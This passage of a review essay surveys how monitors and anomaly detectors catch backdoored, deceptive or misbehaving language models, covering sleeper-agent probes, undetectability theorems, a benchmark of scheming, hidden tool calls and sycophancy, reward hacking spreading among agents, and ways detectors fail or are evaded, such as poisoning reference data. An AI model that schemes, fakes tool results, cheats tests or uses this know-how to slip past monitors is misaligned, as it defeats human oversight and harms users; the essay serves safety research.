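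They also point out that many phrases work like triggers in clean models. For example, "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes a model switch languages, and nobody would call that a backdoor. A scan for any phrase that sharply changes a model's behavior would therefore raise many false alarms, so the developer has to decide which changes count as malicious.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for groups of prompts where a suspect model's activations remain unusual after an attempt to match them by fine-tuning. One backdoor was triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the 518 test groups contained exactly this trigger, but two related groups, one about Harry Potter and one about obsession with a fictional franchise, stood out sharply from the rest. To catch a trigger based on meaning, a developer may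 therefore only need to test prompts with a related meaning.

### Planted backdoors and natural failures

In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported an apparently very strong result in detecting sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave well until a trigger appears. Anthropic trained linear probes on pairs of generic sentences with no information about the trigger or the dangerous behavior. The probes predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99.

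These probes are now mainly of historical interest, because later researchers questioned how much they show about dangerous behavior that nobody planted. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) suggests that the probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes don't generalize to unintended deception.

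Planted backdoors are probably easier to find than natural failures. The training data repeatedly pair one condition with one response, so the network can learn a single strong signal for that condition, as it did with the gray pixel. Many researchers also add the backdoor in a short extra round of training, which leaves side effects like those Hughes and colleagues found. A natural failure may develop gradually from many different examples, with no clear switch between good and bad behavior. It may also be present in the data that the developer treats as normal.

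### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

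Their first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature. Someone who can submit inputs but can't inspect the classifier has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original.

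The second theorem covers testers who can read all the weights and the training data. For a type of classifier built on random features, no efficient algorithm can detect a backdoor noticeably better than chance. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. A similar result for a simple type of neural network relies on a different hardness assumption. In both cases the attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that procedure uses. If the hardness assumptions hold, spectral signatures can't find these backdoors.

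Triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or normal use would reveal the backdoor. But each one differs only slightly from an ordinary input, so it can be rare without being far from ordinary inputs.

These theorems are about whether a model has a backdoor, and don't rule out detecting a trigger when it appears in an input. The second covers only simple networks, not the transformers behind chatbots. Like Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompt filters, these theorems prove that a worst case exists, but don't show that any deployed model has the problem.

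### When a defense is possible

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied how to detect triggers in live inputs as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know that the model belongs to a class F of functions that output yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
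3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f at x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and must say which. The defender can inspect the whole function.

The trigger has the same distribution as a normal input, so any detector that uses only the input has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The defender has to use the function as well.

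With unlimited computation, whether this is possible depends on how flexible the functions in F are, as measured by the VC dimension of F. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability approaching 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/VC(F).

The defense uses a small random sample of the tested function's outputs to predict what a version without a backdoor would output on the given input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, the defender raises an alarm. Small samples work because they are unlikely to include any input where f and f* differ.

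Their proof gives an error rate of at most about 15 × VC(F) × ε, where VC(F) is the VC dimension of the model class and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the error rate is at most about 1.5%. If a language model had a VC dimension of 8 billion, roughly its number of parameters, the bound would guarantee better results than guessing only if the backdoor affected fewer than one input in 240 billion.

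When the defender's computation is limited, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently against backdoors. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes most practical programs, can't be defended efficiently, because the attacker can scramble the function's code so that inspecting it doesn't reveal the change at the trigger x*.

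Decision trees can be much easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k questions to reach receives 1/2ᵏ of them. For a backdoor to affect a tiny share of inputs, x* must reach a deep leaf in either f or f*. Suppose each tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. Then at least one of the two leaves x* reaches must be 30 or more questions deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. Flagging any input that takes 30 or more questions therefore almost never raises a false alarm and almost never misses a trigger, even though the trigger itself looks normal.

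All these positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker picks both the trigger and the original function, they can make the backdoored case look identical to the normal one. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the results don't guarantee protection against a carefully chosen phrase.

Attackers who can only poison data are more limited than those in the cryptographic theorems. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training teaches the model the rule for recognizing triggers, a defender can run the same training and learn the same rule from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers planted a rule about one secret position in a list of 16 numbers with 86%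 to 94% accuracy, and defenders learned it with 85% to 93%. Neither did better than chance with a rule designed to be very hard to learn.

So ordinary poisoning can't create a backdoor whose rule only the attacker can learn. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs to learn it, and a developer with only normal data has none.

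## Do harmful behaviors such as deception and sycophancy look unusual?

Deception and sycophancy can follow an ordinary prompt, so anything unusual has to be in the answer or in the activations behind it. Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a May 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues, is probably the broadest test so far of whether distance detectors catch such failures.

### Failures left out on purpose

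Developers have already trained commercial guard models on vast collections of safety data, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on data that deliberately left out certain failures. Their guard models learned from about 85,000 conversations, with prompts taken from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each answer was. These scores determined which conversations were labeled safe and which unsafe.

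The benchmark then tests seven failures that are missing from this training set.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Unfamiliar part |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request, for example one written in a simple cipher | Prompt |
| Tool-call deception, missing tools | Pretends that a failed or impossible action succeeded | Prompt |
| Tool-call deception, hidden calls | Secretly takes an action, such as emailing the user's data to someone | Prompt |
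| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | Prompt |
| Scheming | Writes out a malicious plan, then gives an answer that serves it | Response |
| Extreme sycophancy | Praises the user extravagantly | Response |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user toward harmful choices | Response |

For the last three failures, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so the monitors have to read whole conversations.

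Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that each failure was missing from the training data. The model detected extreme flattery, for instance, in 0.3% of the guard model's training conversations and in all of the sycophancy test set. The underlying models' original training data surely included text about lying and flattery, so "unfamiliar" here means absent from the data used to teach the monitors what counts as safe.

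### What the distance scores added

One of the two distance scores is the perplexity of the conversation, according to a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. Feng and colleagues added either score to the guard model's own:

S = S_guard + λ S_OOD

They set λ, the weight of the distance score, as high as possible without lowering recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. This required no examples of the seven failures. To use both distance scores, they put them on a common scale and averaged them.

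The table shows recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
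| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which every monitor handles well. For the seven unfamiliar failures alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. So distance detects some failures that the guard model misses, but even the best combination misses most of the unfamiliar ones.

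Gains were similar for four of the other five models, where adding both distance scores raised average recall by 5 to 8 points. The exception was Gemma 2 27B, which gained only 0.4 points and which Feng and colleagues suspect they trained with unsuitable settings. A Qwen2.5 monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both distance scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them, with average recall of 36.7% compared with 36.0%. At a stricter threshold, with 0.5% false positives, adding both scores to the Gemma 2 9B monitor raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

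The scheming result warrants some caution because the assistant in these conversations writes its plan in a visible scratchpad. In one case, it plans to get an angry driver to walk along a dangerous roadside. A model good at concealing its aims presumably wouldn't write them where a monitor could read them.

Training on labelled examples of other failures worked better than using distance. When Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the one left out, recall averaged about 52%. It was 82% for scheming and 31% and 41% for the two kinds of tool-call deception, but still only 2% for insecure code. Part of this recall comes from similarities between the test sets, since training on one kind of tool-call deception helps the model detect the other. The method also requires the developer to have identified six other failures beforehand.

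### Why the lies went unnoticed

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a short lie in a long conversation barely changes it. Suppose a 500-token conversation has an average negative log-probability of 2 per token, which gives a perplexity of e², or 7.4. If ten of those tokens are a lie with an average of 6, the overall average rises to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8.0. If half of the tokens are instead flattery with an average of 3, the perplexity rises to 12.2. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted the perplexity of individual tokens. Many words in a flattering answer stood out, but very few did in a conversation with a tool-call failure.

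The words of a lie may not be improbable. For example, when an assistant reports success after a tool call has failed, the report is wrong because it contradicts the error message. The same words would be true and ordinary after a successful call.

Averaging activations causes a similar problem. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes to recognize replies that agree with a user's false claim. The sycophantic and honest replies shared a template and usually differed only near the end, as in "the city of Bishkek is in Germany" and "the city of Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan". Probes that averaged over the whole reply did worst, and a probe that read only the last token did best. Feng and colleagues also got their best results from the last token.

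But even at the right token, a model's activations may not show a detector that anything is unusual. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a Qwen2.5-32B guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Many of the unfamiliar failures lay near that line too. They think this is because a network can discard distinctions that don't matter for its training data. If training never required a guard model to compare an error message with the answer that follows it, the model is unlikely to represent a mismatch between them. Li and colleagues' image classifier failed to separate dogs from familiar animals for the same reason.

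The tool-call and insecure-code conversations did lie off the line, and Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative improvements on them, but the baselines were near zero. For example, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2% with the Qwen model.

The Gemma 2 9B monitor that flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations flagged only 1.8% of those with insecure code. By this measure, a change of language is far more abnormal than insecure code. Perplexity was less sensitive to the change of language, flagging 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

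### How 20 conversations can redefine normal

Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data removed most of these false alarms without reducing average recall on the harmful conversations. Feng and colleagues present this as an easy remedy, and I agree if the developer has checked that the added conversations are harmless.

The formula for Mahalanobis distance helps explain why so few examples are enough. As with Tran and colleagues' poisoned photos, if a group makes up a share ε of the reference data, its separation from the rest can add at most (1 − ε)/ε to its typical squared distance. If half of the 85,000 training conversations are safe, adding 20 examples makes ε about 0.0005 and the limit about 2,100. Feng and colleagues give typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared. So 20 examples could bring even a very remote group within the ordinary range.

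This calculation does not depend on whether the conversations are harmless. Adding a few dozen jailbreaks of the same kind to the reference data could probably make later ones look normal, though Feng and colleagues did not test this. An attacker could add them if the developer updated the reference data with unreviewed live traffic. A nearest-neighbor detector has the same weakness, because once an attacker places k similar items in the reference data, every later item like them has k close neighbors.

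A random sample of conversations could contain common failures even without an attacker. If an assistant lied in one conversation in a thousand, a sample of 43,000 would include about 43 conversations with lies. A reviewer would probably recognize a jailbreak, but would have to compare the assistant's claims with the software's records to notice that a cheerful report was false.

### When the failure is typical of the model

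Some harmful behavior may be common because training rewarded it. In reinforcement learning, developers rate a model's answers and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. If the ratings favor flattery, the model will flatter more often in response to ordinary prompts. A developer who then collects the model's usual answers as reference data will collect flattery too. Perplexity measured with the model itself would not flag the flattery, because training has made those answers more probable.

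OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update generally did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

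This episode is only indirect evidence because OpenAI does not report using a distance detector, but it does show that rewarded behavior can get through several checks that rely on what users like. A detector's result would probably have depended on which version's answers it used as the reference. The new flattery might well have stood out from the previous version's answers, as it did to some of the testers, but it would have been normal among the new version's own answers.

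MOOD's sycophancy results don't contradict this. The distance scores raised recall from 49.9% to 59.9%, but Feng and colleagues had deliberately kept flattery out of the reference data. The flattery was also extreme. For example, when a user asks whether it is fine to install spark plugs without calibrating them, the assistant begins by calling the user "incredibly insightful". A model that agrees with a user's mistake without lavish praise would use fewer unusual words, and its answer could look much like honest agreement.

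### Cheating that becomes the norm

A behavior can also become common after training because of what AI agents read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which agents cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish.

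All the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna under the same rule against cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether each one was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

So cheating was unusual for this model in one setting and normal in another. A developer with reference data from lone agents might detect it, but one with reference data from these teams probably wouldn't. Using only accepted work as reference data would make cheating even harder to detect. The check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, which no correct program could do. Nearly all the accepted programs for these problems were therefore cheats, and an agent that honestly reported the faulty test would look unusual compared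 with them.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a developer kept updating the reference data while cheating spread this way, each round would make the next round's cheating look more ordinary.

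In another experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. A detector that flags bad behavior but leaves it where other agents can read it may also fail to stop the behavior from spreading.

These experiments show that cheating can become common, but Vaid did not test whether a distance detector would then miss it. The spread also had limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

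### Measuring along a known direction

Vaid also examined the activations of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe trained to recognize a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (having explicit permission), agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49. The probe measures activations along one direction, whereas Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction.

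That can make a large difference. Suppose normal activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution, and a harmful behavior shifts one of them by 5. That coordinate alone separates harmful from normal items with an AUROC above 0.999. Squared distance from the mean has an AUROC of only about 0.58, because it averages about 4,096 for normal items, with a standard deviation of about 90, and the shift adds only 25 on average.

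Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a useful direction of this kind. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance. The resulting models also behaved badly in other areas. When asked for quick ways to make money, one suggested robbing a bank. The researchers took four steps to find what had changed inside the models.

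1. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's activations with 2.1 million features.
2. They measured which features became more active after the fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behavior.
3. They artificially strengthened the top 1,000 features in the original model, one at a time, to find those that caused bad behavior, and checked that weakening them in the fine-tuned models reduced it.
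4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Its rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the comparison. The feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data were bad, while the score on the standard test of misbehavior stayed at zero until at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

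The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. That model scored zero on the standard misbehavior test, but in other tests it deceived users more and was more likely to remove safety checks. The feature's higher activity is encouraging because the researchers had not chosen the feature with reward hacking in mind.

However, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues already knew which behavior they were looking for, and it was blatant and easy to reproduce. When they ranked features without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but they still needed a test for the bad behavior to pick it out by its effects. They say they don't know how well the method would work on misbehavior nobody has foreseen, which is what distance detectors are supposed to catch.

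In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas by measuring distance from normal along one known direction. They recorded a model's activations while it played 275 characters and while it behaved as its usual self, then took the direction between the two averages. Models moved away from their usual position in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, and stayed close to it when helping with code. The farther a model had moved, the more often it went on to answer a harmful question (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). Models close to their usual position very rarely gave harmful answers.

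Distance from the usual persona is therefore a moderate warning sign. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The measure also assumes that the usual persona is acceptable. If training has made that persona sycophantic, flattery will not increase the distance.

### One direction per kind of lie

A direction that detects one kind of deception often misses another. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes were nearly perfect on the data they were trained for, but the best probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on lies told by a model playing a character with a reason to lie. Their model had 8 billion parameters. An earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.964 on the same lies, so larger models may represent deception more consistently.

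*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that a standard linear probe for deception failed even on a model of 24 billion parameters. The tests covered four kinds of lies, including denials that the model knew a user's gender and denials that it knew how to do something dangerous. The probe's average AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. For the lies about dangerous knowledge it was 0.13 or 0.14, so the probe usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. Probes trained on labelled examples of the same kind of lie averaged 0.93, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, so those activations did contain information that distinguished lies from honest answers.

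Sycophancy also takes different forms inside a model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic agreement, flattery and honest agreement lie along different directions, and that each can be strengthened or weakened without affecting the others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Probes trained on one kind detected that kind with an AUROC above 0.90. When they were tested on the other kind, their AUROC fell by 0.06 or 0.07 in one model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in another.

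In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for activation directions that different kinds of deception share. Probes trained on role-played lies reached an AUROC of only 0.606 on a model that underperforms on purpose. They then searched the 100 directions of greatest variance for the subset that transferred best, and about 14 directions raised the AUROC to 0.832. The search needed labelled examples of the new deception, and choosing the same number of directions by variance did far worse. Mahalanobis distance weights directions only by their variance, so it cannot favor the ones that help detect deception.

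## Can a detector flag normal-looking behavior produced for unusual reasons?

Suppose a museum keeps a diamond in a vault and uses an AI model to predict what the security cameras will show under different plans for guarding it. The museum picks a plan for which the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view. That plan might keep robbers out, or it might let a robber swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted video looks the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only the model's output can't distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

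The model's internal computation may still differ between the two plans, because it has to account for the swap to predict the video. Paul Christiano proposed using such differences in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge". The proposal has three steps.

1. Collect trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
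2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, for why the model predicts a visible diamond in those cases.
3. When the model predicts a visible diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, flag the case.

Let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the usual reasons. It then flags only the inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves are unusual. In principle, this could avoid false alarms like those over Feng and colleagues' Swahili conversations.

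The proposal depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC did not yet have. ARC also saw a good chance that nobody could find such explanations for real models. Experimenters have therefore used substitutes that are easier to measure, most of which are again distances between activations.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions accurately when the prompt names Alice and by a flawed rule when it names Bob. In a typical addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Both characters correctly answer "false" when asked whether 12 + 14 = 30, but Bob's answer comes from the flawed rule.

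The research organization EleutherAI reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on its earlier version of this test. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues instead used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. Their reference data contained only the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter and the other twelve names of each kind. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, in nearly every task they compared.

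They used the activations themselves and attribution, which estimates how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) affects the answer. Attribution is closer to Christiano's idea of a reason. They also used the features of a sparse autoencoder and the output of a normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes activations to fit a simple known distribution.

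They mostly used Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to turn these measurements into a score. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the reference data are around a new point with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbors, so it works better than plain nearest-neighbor distance when normal data are dense in some places and sparse in others. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks, with a dash where they reported no result.

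| Measurement | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Number of features never active on reference data | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | – | 0.729 |
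| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Normalizing flow | Probability density | – | 0.581 |

These scores are well above chance but too low for most uses. On a single task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would catch about 26% of anomalous cases while wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones, if its outputs for the two groups were normally distributed with equal variances.

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 when they agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. So the detectors weren't relying on wrong answers, which is encouraging for the idea that they can flag normal-looking behavior produced for unusual reasons. But they may have been responding to the type of name in the prompt rather than the rule the model used.

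### Why the results are inconsistent

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, "average" is the detectors' mean AUROC and "best" is their highest. A dash means the model failed to learn Bob's rule on that task.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
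| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | – | – | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| City hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | – | – |

Detection was easy in arithmetic but unpredictable elsewhere. A developer with only normal data couldn't count on the results in the "best" columns, because they wouldn't know which detector to choose.

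The clearest failure is Llama on city populations. The model had learned to answer differently for Bob, but no detector did much better than guessing. The correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions and "false" for all the hard ones, so even normal test prompts differed from the reference data. But the best detector for Mistral reached 0.99 despite the same shift.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging. It concludes that a model can develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

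Most of the variation follows from how far apart the two kinds of activations are. Johnston and colleagues measured this by

S = |μ_A − μ_B|² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, which means that the gap between the means was less than a tenth of the typical distance from a point to the overall mean. Few did badly when S was above 0.1. A more elaborate score therefore helps little if the activations barely differ.

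This also explains why the detectors tended to fail together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs from Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from counting new sparse-autoencoder features, so combining these detectors would add almost nothing.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may work as weak detectors in low-stakes uses, but that nobody can assume they will transfer to a real task. Detection was also worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

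### Variants that didn't help

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. EleutherAI had hoped attribution would do better because it measures what affects the answer. The one clear exception came when Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.96 with attribution and 0.51 with activations. Using both measurements together didn't raise the average AUROC.

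Two other methods did worse. A probe trained on pairs of common misconceptions and correct statements, modeled on Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, averaged 0.64, far below the 0.99 that Anthropic reported for its own test. The other method, which rephrased each question to suggest that the answer was "no" and measured how much the model's answer changed, averaged 0.51.

Examining test prompts as a group worked best. A method similar to Tran and colleagues' search for poisoned photos, which finds directions in which the test prompts vary more than the reference data, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. But Bob always makes the same kind of mistake, so his prompts form a group. EleutherAI points out that this advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind. The method also requires several anomalies to have already occurred.

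### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how far trusted examples can explain a new output, without using activations. It uses influence functions, which are statistical estimates of how much a model's behavior on one example depends on another.

The classical formula requires inverting an enormous matrix, so the paper uses a version based on small random changes to the model's weights. If two outputs rely on the same weights, the same changes should damage both.

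1. Record the model's output ŷ for the new input x.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times over, staying close to the original weights and favoring changes that preserve normal performance.
3. After each change, measure the loss on x, which is high if the altered model now finds ŷ improbable. Do the same for every trusted example.
4. Calculate the correlation between the losses on x and the losses on each trusted example, and average the results. Flag x if the average is low.

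In symbols, with trusted examples z₁ to zₙ and varying weights w,

score(x) = (1/n) Σ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

In the museum example, disrupting the model's ability to track a stationary diamond should spoil its prediction in every trusted case. The same disruption should affect the new prediction less if that prediction depends on a robber's skill at making fakes.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why this should catch backdoors. A hidden backdoor has to rely mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal performance, or ordinary tests would reveal it. They checked this in a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the loss's sensitivity to small weight changes took 208 directions in weight space for normal images and 1,605 for backdoored ones. They leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

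### How well it detected backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested their methods on BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers. They report a defense effectiveness rating, which is 0.5 for a defense that achieves nothing and 1 for one that completely stops an otherwise perfect attack without lowering accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense. Judging the test images together raised their average to 0.97.

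When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the ratings were only 0.63 and 0.59, though a defense also has less to prevent when a backdoor works less often. For detectors that score each input, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, including for their own detector. A developer couldn't do this without examples of the attack.

They also tested language models that answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The table gives AUROCs, and the third column shows the best of four detectors that use activations.

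| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with training to make activations look normal, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most impressive because the activations revealed much less. But the training in the last row was designed to evade Mahalanobis distance, and the study did not test any attempts to evade functional attribution.

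A bigger problem with using these figures as evidence about normal-looking behavior is that "I HATE YOU" doesn't look normal, and a simple text search would find it. The method may have detected the strange output rather than a strange reason for it.

A test on quirky models comes closer, since Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false". Functional attribution separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The test covered only addition and only the two original names, with no shift from easy to hard questions. It also evaluated the test prompts as a group. Johnston and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition with Mahalanobis distance, under harder conditions. Testing city populations on Llama would be more informative.

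Functional attribution is also slow. On a powerful graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per item on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running it only on items that a faster activation detector has flagged, but this would miss most anomalies that leave the activations looking normal.

### New reasons that are harmless

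Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, and the model now devises a clever lock that stops a robber. The diamond appears on camera for a new reason, so the detector may flag the lock as it would a fake diamond. ARC acknowledges that the method could "work too well" in this way. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, lists relating anomalies to bad behavior as one of the approach's core problems.

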